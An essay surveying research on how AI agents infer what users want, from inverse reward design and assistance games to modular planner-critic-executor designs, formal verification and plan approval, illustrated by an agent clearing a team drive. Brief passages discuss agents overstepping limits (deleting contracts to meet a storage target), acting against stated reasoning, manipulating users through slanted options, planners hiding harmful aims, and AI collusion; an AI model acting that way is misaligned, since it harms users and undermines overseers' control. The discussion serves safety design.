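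Alice's reward function still contains useful information, because she chose it to produce good behaviour on the ground she was thinking about. Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward function if it leads to behaviour that she would truly value in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β*V*)

Here *V* is the average true value of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows the stated reward, and β is higher for a more reliable designer. The robot can use Bayes' rule to infer, from the reward Alice wrote, which rewards she might have meant.

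The training environment contains no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains Alice's choice of reward function just as well as one that favours it. The robot therefore learns nothing from her choice about whether lava is good or bad.

The robot must also act sensibly under this uncertainty. Suppose that crossing the lava is worth either −10 or +10 points, with equal probability, and that the shortcut saves 2 points in travel. Crossing gains 2 points on average, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the route with the best worst case. That robot goes round the lava, because crossing could lose 8 points.

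*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on small simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Lava covered 5% of each test map. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground. A robot using inverse reward design still entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Both did much worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could label ground only as dirt, grass or a target. The literal robot went wrong because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot using inverse reward design faced a harder inference, because it considered only rewards that were weighted sums of the 50 numbers, and the classifier's labels could not be calculated that way.

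Alice was simulated too, so the experiments do not show how well the assumption describes real designers. The method also works only if the possibilities the robot considers include the true reward or something close to it. The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that Alice had not foreseen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be needed.

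An agent could interpret the manager's request in a similar way. If he was thinking of video footage when he wrote "old files", his words are good evidence of what he wants done with footage, but not with contracts. However, the robot is told which environment Alice designed for, whereas the agent has no record of what the manager was thinking of.

### Assistance games

Alice writes her reward function once and takes no further part, but an earlier framework keeps the person involved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The game begins with a randomly chosen state of the world and a randomly chosen parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. In each round,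 both see the state and act, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, determined by the person's reward function, so the robot does best by finding out what the person wants and helping to achieve it.

An assistance game differs from watching people and inferring their goals because it gives the person a reason to explain and the robot a reason to ask. Someone who just makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because a robot watching them never learns where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate.

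An example in the 2016 paper shows how teaching can help. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every θ from 0 to 1. The true value is 0.52, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips.

If the person maximizes her score in her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ, the value of a paperclip to her, is between 0.5 and 1, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to her, for a total of 47.84. If she instead makes one of each item, she gets only 1.00 in her turn, but the robot infers that she is roughly indifferent and makes 50 of each, which brings the total to 51.00. She gives up 0.04 points in her turn and gains 3.2 in the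 robot's. A system that assumes people always act efficiently will therefore misjudge users who are trying to show it something.

Computing the best strategies is hard, though far easier than in most games between two partly informed players, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to track only the state of the world and its own beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation needed by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally. Even so, most experiments before 2025 used small grids and at most about ten possible goals.

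### An assistant for building houses

Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the plan. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect change loses 1 point.

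An assistant trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Its replacement, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose among them. In the first round of simulated tests, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

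Training also needed a simulated person. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players badly and built much too fast. A better model combined planning with imitation of real players, using data from 18 sessions with five people. Laidlaw and colleagues then used this simulated person to compare their assistant with two that resemble common commercial designs. One predicted what the person would do next, as autocomplete does, and the other added supervised fine-tuning on a human expert's help.

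| Assistant | House completed | Person's block changes | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the rest.

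These results show that a system can learn a complicated goal from a person's actions. They are weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current training methods, because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate and the study did not include a comparison with full RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues considered full RLHF hard to apply because a single move to the left or right is difficult to rate.

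In Minecraft, the developers can also describe every possible goal as a grid of blocks, score every action exactly, and simulate a player fairly well from a small amount of data. All three are hard on a team drive, where nobody has a list of everything the manager might want from his files or a formula for the value of a contract.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that modern language-model agents don't use assistance games because of this difference, since real users' preferences are open-ended and change during a conversation. It proposes that the agent keep a list of possible goals in ordinary language, with a probability for each, and add or remove goals as the person talks. Usefully, people can also read the list. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also describes goals in ordinary language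 and uses a language model to simulate the user. To make the test realistic, the assistant's model of the user differs from the one used to run the test.

### Written rules

A developer can also write a description of how a model should treat requests and use it in training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both do this and rank the sources of instructions. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Anthropic's constitution gives most trust to Anthropic, then to the business that deploys Claude, then to the user, but the order is less strict. Under both documents, text that an agent finds in a file has no authority of its own. If a memo on the team drive says "delete this folder", the agent should treat that as information about the memo.

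Both documents ask the model to fill gaps in a request by considering its purpose as well as its wording, and to take particular care before doing anything destructive. The Model Spec says an agent working on its own should stay within limits agreed with the user, which can cover side tasks, side effects and spending. The constitution compares Claude to a conscientious professional who keeps to what they have been asked and authorised to do.

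Such rules settle some conflicts, but the agent has to interpret the instructions first. Suppose the IT department deployed the agent with an instruction to delete files after seven years, and the manager asks it to keep everything about one client. If the instructions conflict, the department's takes priority. But the department may have meant seven years as a default that staff can override, or it may have a legal duty to delete the files. The agent cannot work out from the ranking which is true. Similarly, an agent with a rule against exceeding its authorised scope still has to work out whether "clear old files" authorises it to empty the recycle bin.

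The documents also describe only what the companies want, so evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from watching it work.

### Training on whole conversations

If rating single answers discourages questions, a developer can reward the model for how the whole conversation turns out. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. For each possible reply, a second language model played the user and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average score of these simulated conversations, where each score combined success at the task with another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length. A question could therefore earn a high reward if it led to a better result later.

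The trained model did better than the original on all three types of task, including when the original had a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions:

| | Original | Original, prompted to ask | Trained on whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the intended document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

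Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance. In mathematics, the relative improvement was 32%, but this was an increase of four percentage points, and the model still got more than four in five of these hard problems wrong. The largest gains were in interactivity, which another language model judged. A study with 201 crowdworkers gives some independent support. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher, and people spent 10.4% less time on their documents.

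The simulated users in CollabLLM know what they want, even if they do not mention it at first. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies users who have not decided. Someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may be unable to say what kind, but may recognise the right one after reading a draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. Its simulated user has a hierarchy of increasingly specific wishes, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat, and can express a wish only after the assistant has brought it up. The model earns a point for each wish it helps the user discover, minus a penalty for long replies.

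In these conversations, prompting Llama to help users work out what they wanted made it worse at doing so. In a drawing task, the share of hidden wishes it uncovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%, excluding wishes that every model or no model found. This was mainly because it asked questions that the simulated user could not answer. Qwen3-8B, another small model, offered concrete options when prompted and improved. Training improved discovery by about 10% over the best alternative, and in a study with 75 people, satisfaction was also higher and completion times were shorter.

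The simulated user's preferences exist from the start, so the assistant can only uncover them, whereas a real person may form a preference because of what the assistant offers. For example, if the agent shows the manager only two archiving plans, he may come to want one of them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover this kind of influence or users who change their minds.

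*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a more general problem with simulated users, which is that language models trained as assistants are poor at playing users, even with suitable prompts. In the paper's experiments, assistants performed worse when talking to a model trained specifically on what real users write than when talking to the usual simulated users. A model trained with simulated users of the usual kind may therefore learn to work well with a user who is clearer and more cooperative than the office manager.

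Another way to reward a question is to measure how much the answer reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small separate model, a *clarifier*, to ask questions on behalf of an agent that handles customer-service tasks. Its reward was the change in how probable it found the user's true goal:

Reward = average log-probability of the goal's words after the answer − the same average before the question

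If the typical probability of each word rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the reward is ln(0.60/0.50), or about 0.18. Asking nothing gives a reward of zero, so a distracting question scores worse than no question. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger, untrained clarifier asked more than twice as many questions and slightly reduced the success rate.

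The training requires a record of each user's true goal, which developers rarely have outside a test environment. The study also suggests that asking better questions has limited benefit. One of the agents succeeded at 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague, and adding the trained clarifier raised this to 17.8%. When Deng and colleagues gave the agent the user's full intent at the start, its success rate was still only 18%. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information about what the user wanted.

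Even a helpful answer may not lead a model to the right goal. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this by prompting language models, without additional training. They gave the models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only part of a goal and held false beliefs about the starting situation. The models also saw the plan the person expected, and had to list the complete goal. None asked a question unless prompted to. The table shows how often two models listed the complete goal correctly, first without questions and then with answers from another language model that played the person.

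| Puzzle type | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driving deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped greatly in the blocks puzzle but made Qwen worse in the other four. After receiving answers, both models more often added goals that the person did not have, with Qwen doing so in 36% of its lists, up from 11%. This was partly because the simulated person sometimes gave false information. At other times it listed the whole goal, which makes some of the successes less impressive. The results reveal little about models trained to ask, but they show that a model can ask a relevant question and still misuse the answer.

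### What training leaves unknown

Training can teach a model which goals are common and how to interpret evidence about a particular user's goal. The AssistanceZero assistant, for example, learned what houses look like, but in one session it built the walls too high because it had no evidence of how tall the player wanted them. It inferred the intended height when the player broke a block.

The same limit applies to a language model, however good its training. Suppose two managers send an agent the same sentence about old files, and the agent sees identical records for both offices. One manager wants the files archived and the other wants them deleted, but the agent has no basis for treating the requests differently. If 60% of such managers want archiving, an agent that does not ask will be right at most 60% of the time.

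## The case for dividing the system into parts

Dividing a system into modules can reduce the harm from an agent's wrong guess about what the manager wants. The manager may see the guess before any files are moved, a checking module may reject it, or the module that carries it out may lack permission to do much harm. But the division cannot by itself supply information about what he wants if it is missing from both his request and the company's records.

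### Five reasons to divide the work

Supporters of modular design argue that narrower tasks are easier to specify. Nobody can write down everything the manager wants from his drive, but "list every file over 1 GB and the date somebody last opened it" has few possible readings, and anyone can check the result. Some part of the system still has to decide that this is the right list to ask for, so most of the interpretation moves to the module that breaks up the request.

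An explicit plan also shows how the system has interpreted the request. A single model can remove files without stating what it took "old" to mean, but a separate planner has to give the executor something like "files unchanged for three years". The manager can object to that, though his objection helps only if the executor follows the plan. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), which examines the source code of 13 coding agents, cites an earlier analysis in which agents' actions departed from their stated reasoning in 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. These mismatches correlated strongly with failure.

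A separate module can check an agent's work. The agent that listed "keep signed contracts" in its plan and then removed them was trying to meet a storage target. A module that only compares each action with the list of limits has no such target, so it has less reason to approve removing the contracts. This check helps most when the module makes different mistakes from the planner.

Short tasks with fixed ends limit how far an agent can drift from the request. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of starting to stray at each step. Over 100 steps, the chance that it strays at least once is about 63%. Dividing the run into ten tasks of ten steps, with a reliable check after each, means a mistake can affect at most ten steps before it is caught, instead of up to 100. The chance of straying at least once stays the same.

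Finally, the user can choose between proposals before the system acts. If the manager chooses a plan to archive over a plan to delete, he supplies the fact that the agent was missing. Showing him a plan or a choice therefore gives the system new information about what he wants. Narrow tasks, separate checks and short runs do not, although they help the system use the information it already has and limit the damage when it is wrong.

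### Services instead of one all-purpose agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a collection of services could provide the same general abilities as a single powerful agent that makes and carries out its own plans. Early discussions of advanced AI had often assumed such an agent. In Drexler's model, *comprehensive AI services*, separate systems would translate, design, test or drive, and some would develop new services when people needed them. Although he was writing about superintelligence, his account of how a person's wishes would enter such a system also applies to ordinary software.

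Drexler observes that developers conventionally limit a task's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. For the team drive, the purpose might be to free 150 GB. The system might be allowed to act only on that drive, use an hour of computing and no money, and change some file locations as a side effect. With these limits, it could misjudge which files are old, but it could not buy storage or reorganise the company's email.

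The limits don't have to define the task formally. Drexler gives the example of machine translation, which developers can build without a formal specification of what it means to translate a language, because the training data, scoring method and resource limits together imply the task. This suggests that not every module needs a complete contract. The example applies less well to the manager's request, because developers have millions of example translations but no examples of his drive tidied to his satisfaction.

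For larger jobs, Drexler describes an engineering design system with several layers. A conversational layer produces an informal description from what the client says, sketches or points to. A second layer translates that description into a technical specification, and the client and system refine the objectives and constraints together. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. Designs that pass further screening may go into use, and experience with them informs later designs.

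The client expresses their intent in conversation and again when reviewing the candidates. They do not have to write the technical specification, but they must notice if the system has written the wrong one. Drexler expects models that predict human approval and disapproval to help. Developers could train these models on news, history, fiction, law and other records of how people judge each other's conduct. Such a model could add a constraint that the client forgot. It could also show when to consult people, since the system has a reason to ask if the model predicts that they would care about an action but cannot predict whether they would approve. Deleting the 2018 party photographs might be such a case.

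Drexler also wants systems to offer sets of options with their costs, benefits and risks. Systems could manipulate users through how they present these options, and he proposes to reduce this danger by changing what developers reward. Suppose an archiving plan is worth 8 points to the manager if he adopts it. He has a 50% chance of adopting it if the description is frank, and a 90% chance if it is slanted. If developers score the adviser on final results, the frank description earns an average of 4 points and the slanted one 7.2, so the adviser learns to slant. If they score it on the result assuming the manager adopts the plan, both descriptions earn 8 and slanting gains nothing. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

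### Proposers, critics and executors

Drexler proposed the *open agency* model in 2023, when large language models could already switch between many tasks with only a change of prompt. Open agency divides a consequential task among roles, an arrangement also called a *role architecture*. Generative models draft several plans, critics help people select one, and other agents carry it out in small steps, with schedules and budgets. Monitors compare the results with the plan and trigger revisions.

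| Role | Work on the team drive | How intent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, or planner | Drafts plans to archive, compress or delete | The manager's request, as a prompt |
| Critic | Points out that one plan would remove contracts | The standards in its instructions, and its general knowledge |
| Manager | Chooses or rejects a plan | Directly |
| Executor | Moves the files in the chosen plan | Only through the plan and its limits |
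| Monitor | Reports files that moved unexpectedly | The plan, its limits and any later instructions |

The proposers produce far more plans than anyone will use, so a bad plan does little harm as long as somebody rejects it. Drexler also thinks this arrangement makes goals easier to change. A single agent with a fixed goal might resist a new one, whereas a planning model plans for whatever goal is in its next prompt.

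Someone still has to write the request and the critics' standards. A critic could supply the point about contracts from general knowledge, but it would not know about a promise the manager made by phone. The executor is in the weakest position because it may see only the plan. If the plan omits a limit the manager gave at the start, the executor may be unable to recover it.

Drexler thinks a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game. He thinks open agency fits best where people would already divide the work, as when they build a factory or develop a drug, but he says it also applies to travel planning, where the only action is making reservations. Clearing a team drive is similar, because the difficult part is deciding what to do and a simple program can move the files.

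### Replacing a checker's opinion with a proof

A critic's assessment may be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stronger check for systems that could cause serious harm. The check has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

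The protection of contracts makes a small example. Let *f* be any signed contract and *t* any moment during the work. The specification could be:

copies(*f*, *t*) ≥ 1

where copies(*f*, *t*) is the number of recoverable copies in company storage. The world model would describe what each file command does, including what happens if the connection fails halfway through a move. The verifier would then try to prove that no sequence of commands the agent could issue breaks the rule. Testing the agent on 1,000 drives would provide weaker evidence, because the next drive may differ from all of them.

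Such a proof depends on how the specification identifies a contract. If the specification defines contracts as the files in "Contracts", the earlier script that cleared "Contracts_2019" passes verification and the 2019 contracts are deleted. If it refers to the company's register of signed agreements, the verifier should reject the script. Formal verification can catch the programmer's error, but only after somebody has described contracts correctly.

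The world model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a calculation for a system that provably meets its specification over *n* steps. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower limit is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A long unattended run therefore needs a much more accurate model than a short task.

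They rank ways of writing the specification from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, where it encodes everything people might want in every context. At Level 2, an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets a specification written in ordinary language, as when an agent checks its work against the sentence "keep anything important". Level 3 uses hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as the rule about copies. Higher levels add learned concepts, formal specifications that AI writes and people audit, and more comprehensive hand-written rules.

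Specifications can come from several people. Dalrymple and colleagues say that, ideally, society would decide the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation, and engineers would express it formally. They admit that "harm" is vague and that neither measurable proxies nor preferences learned from data fully solve the problem. For an office drive, the IT department could write the rule about copies once for everybody, but it could not specify in advance what each manager will mean by "old".

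AI systems might help here by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. For example, one definition of a contract might include unsigned drafts and another might leave them out. A system that found such a draft could ask the manager which definition he meant. Answering that question is much easier for him than writing either definition.

The framework also requires that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to continue once it has done so. A fixed target for free space has the same effect. But an agent that did nothing would also satisfy a specification that only forbids harm, so the goal has to come from another source.

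The approach looks most practical where somebody has already described the intended behaviour precisely. For instance, when AI translates a program from one language to another, the original program largely serves as the specification. The *Safeguarded AI* programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

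### What current agent systems contain

Ordinary agents borrow from all of these ideas, though usually without formal guarantees. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes a full set of components and argues that reliability depends mainly on how they fit together. The table lists what each component does. Its last column is an interpretation, since many components serve both purposes.

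| Component | Job | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Goal manager | Turns a request or an alert into a task | Fidelity to intent |
| Planner | Breaks the task into steps | Capability, and fidelity if the user sees the plan |
| Tool router | Chooses a tool and fills in its settings | Capability |
| Execution gateway | Validates settings, simulates the action where possible, then runs it | Fidelity to stated limits |
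| Memory | Keeps notes on the current task and records of past ones | Capability, and fidelity if it preserves the user's limits |
| Verifier | Compares plans and commands with rules and known hazards | Fidelity to written rules |
| Supervisor | Enforces budgets, stops the run or calls a person | Both |

Real systems rarely divide so neatly. Seven of the 13 coding agents that Rombaut examined rely mainly on *ReAct*, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. Eleven combine several kinds of loop, such as planning before executing, or writing code, running tests and repairing whatever fails. Some try several solutions and search among them. In such systems, planning and checking may be stages of one model's work rather than separate modules.

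The number of tools the model can call ranges from none to 37. Aider, the agent with none, relies on the user to find the relevant files. Every agent that gives the model more autonomy lets it read, search, edit and run code. The agents differ much more in how they manage a growing context. Rombaut counted seven strategies for doing this.

He groups the features he studied into three layers, which cover how an agent decides what to do next, how it acts on code, and how it manages context, state and models. None of the layers is devoted to working out what the user meant. This partly reflects what he set out to study, but it also fits the original purpose of many of the systems, which was to resolve software issues automatically. Even a test suite, the most common checker, mainly helps the agent finish. Code can pass every test and still include a feature the developer never asked for.

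It is harder to establish whether dividing the system into parts makes agents more reliable. Nowaczyk's case is an engineering argument based on design principles and an imagined fleet of vehicles, not an experimental result. Rombaut points out that comparisons of real agents often change the model and the harness together. One study compared an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running on DeepSeek-V3, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

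Some evidence suggests that a simple structure can compete with a freer one. Agentless is a system that finds faulty code, proposes repairs and ranks them in a fixed sequence, without letting the model choose its next step. Its developers reported that it could match or exceed freer agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. These issues are well described, however, so the result does not measure whether an agent can understand a vague one.

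### The team drive, module by module

In Nowaczyk's example, a vehicle overheats. The agent forms a hypothesis, checks it against known failures, simulates what will happen next, and either reduces the vehicle's power reversibly or calls a person. An agent with the same components could handle the manager's request similarly.

Suppose the drive holds 980 GB and its limit is 1,000 GB. The goal manager turns "stop hitting the storage limit" into the task of bringing usage below 850 GB. The user never mentioned 850, but without some figure the task has no end. If the goal manager had set a target of 400 GB, every later module could have worked perfectly and still removed far more data than the user wanted.

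The planner requests a storage report and drafts three plans: archive 160 GB of video that nobody has opened for a year, delete that video, or archive 12,000 documents that nobody has changed for three years. The documents occupy only 25 GB, so archiving them would miss the target. The verifier also finds signed contracts among them. It accepts the plan to delete the video because the company's retention policy covers documents and does not mention video.

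The manager now has two plans to choose from. If the description of the deletion plan reads "140 video files, including client interviews", he may remember his promise to keep one client's footage. If it reads "unused media", he may approve the plan. No module has information about the promise, so the description is the best chance of bringing it to light before the footage is deleted.

Suppose he chooses the archive. The tool router turns the plan into commands to move files, and the execution gateway simulates them. The simulation shows that the archive folder counts towards the same storage limit, so moving the files there would free no space. The gateway blocks the commands and reports the reason, and the planner finds an archive on another company server. The supervisor allows one hour for the work and stops it if any file fails to arrive intact.

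The system's log would help explain a missing contract later. But it cannot show that the 850 GB target was wrong unless somebody compares that target with what the manager wanted.

### Why users might prefer a single agent

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will favour systems that act without asking, because every stop for approval takes time. Its main target is proposals to limit AI to giving advice, but the same pressure applies to a modular system that waits for a person's approval. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a process, making everything else instantaneous can at most double its speed. To go faster, a company has to remove the overseer. Competition also favours systems that act because users want results more than advice.

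Branwen doubts that the overseer adds much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, they at first improved on the computer's choices. As the programs got better, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Overseers who trust a system may also stop checking it, and the system's summary of a proposal may leave out the drawback that matters to them.

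Branwen argues that the best agent should be at least as capable as the best adviser, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. It may be more capable, because it can decide which data to collect and how much computation to use. The argument assumes that the agent can learn when acting does not help. For the manager's request, learning this is much of the problem, because the agent would have to know exactly when to stop and show him a plan.

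The chess comparison also leaves out intent. Both the player and the computer know that the goal is checkmate, so the player contributes only skill, and eventually the computer has more of it. The manager's approval is useful because he knows what he wants done with the files, even though he is no better than the agent at sorting them. The agent does not automatically learn what he wants by becoming more skilful.

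Drexler accepts that the need for speed will favour automatic decisions in areas such as missile guidance and financial trading. He expects quality to matter more than speed in larger decisions, and notes that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A person under pressure can pick one quickly, or approve in advance a strategy that lets the system respond on its own. For example, the manager could approve one rule for all video instead of reviewing 140 files.

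Whether human review is worth the delay depends on how serious the mistakes would be. Suppose a review takes five minutes, and skipping it leaves a 5% chance of an error that takes three hours to repair. Without review, repairs would take an average of nine minutes per task, so reviewing saves time overall if it prevents more than about 56% of these errors. Review would rarely be worthwhile for renaming temporary files, but it nearly always would be when a mistake could lose an irreplaceable contract.

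Branwen was right that developers would build agents and people would use them. Rombaut describes coding agents that work with less and less human oversight. Seven of the 13 he covers each had more than 15,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yet the software around their models still contains separate tools, stages and tests. Commercial pressure seems to threaten the user's role in these systems more than their division into parts.

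### Parts that pass while the whole fails

A system whose modules all meet their specifications can fail even a patient user. Suppose the planner meets its target for free space and the verifier confirms that every file has arrived in the archive. A security module then makes the archive private, as its rules require for new folders. As a result, only the manager can open last year's project files on Monday.

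*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that navigation apps can cause a similar problem. An app can give each driver the best available route and still make traffic worse overall, because many drivers follow its advice at once. Drexler acknowledges that interactions among services in his own model could also produce harmful behaviour that no single service was built to pursue, and he calls for further study of how to avoid it.

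Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting from a requirement for the whole system. Engineers break this requirement into obligations for the components, then prove that each component meets its obligations and that together these are enough to meet the system requirement. The whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but nobody can fully define what it means to recognise one correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that many AI components have no formal specification, and they cite techniques for inferring what each component must guarantee to the others.

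For the team drive, a requirement that "colleagues can still open the files they use" would have exposed the conflict between the archive and the security rule, if somebody had thought to include it. Checking the whole result is therefore valuable, but the problem of the unwritten limit recurs at the level of the system.

Dividing the system can also cause this kind of failure, because each module sees only part of the original request and details can get lost between modules. A single model with the manager's complete message in its context at least avoids that loss.

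### One model in every role

Drexler's 2019 account relies on diversity among AI services, which he compares to engineering teams that submit competing proposals to independent reviewers. He says that such checks depend on the contributors being independent. A present-day developer may instead use one language model as the planner, critic and executor, with a different prompt for each role. If that model misinterprets "old" as referring to the date of creation, it may write the mistake into the plan and then approve it as the critic.

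Drexler says that open agency describes roles and the relationships between them, and that one highly capable model could fill all the roles. He argues elsewhere that giving AI systems different information and objectives would make it difficult for them to collude deceptively. But two copies of a model can make the same mistake without colluding, so this approach protects the manager less from a shared misunderstanding than from collusion.

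A more fundamental objection is that a model clever enough to plan difficult work could be as dangerous in that one role as a single powerful agent. A planner with aims of its own might write a harmful plan that looks harmless. Drexler answers that the planner must still put its plan into a form that other components can carry out, that people and critics can reject poorly explained plans, and that the executor acts within a limited task. These measures help only as far as somebody can recognise a harmful plan. A person can still read a list of 140 files to clear from a drive, but harmful plans become harder to recognise as plans grow more complicated.

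Using one model throughout therefore weakens the argument for a separate checker more than the other arguments for dividing the system. The manager can still read the plan and choose between proposals, whichever model wrote them. If the executor's account has no permission to delete files, the executor cannot delete a contract, even when the planner and the critic both agree that it should.

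## Writing the request up and checking the result against it

The system could restate the manager's request more precisely as a plan, which he reads before any files move, or as a requirements document, a set of tests or a formal specification. In each case the manager corrects the draft, the agent does the work, and a checker compares the result with the corrected version. The checker may be an ordinary program, another language model or the manager himself.

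### What each form can express

| Form | Example for the team drive | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "1. List video that nobody has opened for a year. 2. Copy it to the archive server. 3. Remove the originals." | Steps and their order | Limits on the whole job, unless someone writes them into the steps |
| Requirements document | "Keep signed contracts. Colleagues must still find what they need." | Almost any wish, with the reason for it | A condition that a program can check without interpreting it |
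| Tests | "Afterwards, Ana can open the 2019 Harlow contract, and the drive holds less than 850 GB." | The right result in particular cases | Anything about the files that no test covers |
| Formal specification | "Every file in the register of signed agreements has at least one recoverable copy." | A rule for every file, including those nobody thought of | Wishes that nobody can define, such as "keep anything important" |

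A program can measure the space on a drive without interpreting anything, but a checker that must judge whether colleagues can "find what they need" may misread the phrase just as the agent did.

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean the automatic translation of an informal request into specifications that a program can check. Tests take the least effort to write. Developers can also add conditions that the software checks whenever it runs, or write rules that a verifier proves the program follows for every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and software can generate the program from them. 3DGen, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has used this last approach to produce verified programs for reading 20 standard network data formats. However, it started from published internet standards, which describe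 a format in far more detail than a manager would use to describe his drive.

Some coding tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, organise a coding agent's work around requirements written only in ordinary language. Lahiri thinks this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but he points out that no program can check the code against such a document.

### Approving a plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a lead agent drafts a plan and other agents browse the web, write code or handle files. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent assigned to it. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept the draft, and work starts only after the user accepts. The lead agent must get approval again before changing the plan.

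The format has no separate place for limits. "Leave the contracts alone" is not a step, so the manager would have to add it to the details of every step that might affect the contracts.

Microsoft's researchers first tested the system with a language model playing the user, on 162 questions that require web searches, files or code. The agents answered 30.3% correctly without a user, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. This is weak evidence about intent, because the questions have fixed answers and the simulated user knew how to find them. The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, which may explain some of the gain.

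Twelve people then used the system for an hour each. They ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and worked out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven edited plans, usually to add preferences of their own, and one found it easier to correct a plan than to write one. The sessions also revealed several ways for a misunderstanding to survive approval:

- The system assumed that one participant did not live in Washington State when it looked up prices for the Seattle aquarium. An assumption like this may never appear in a plan whose steps are "find the prices" and "compare the totals".
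- One participant said they were lenient with plans because they had never used the system and did not know what to expect from it.
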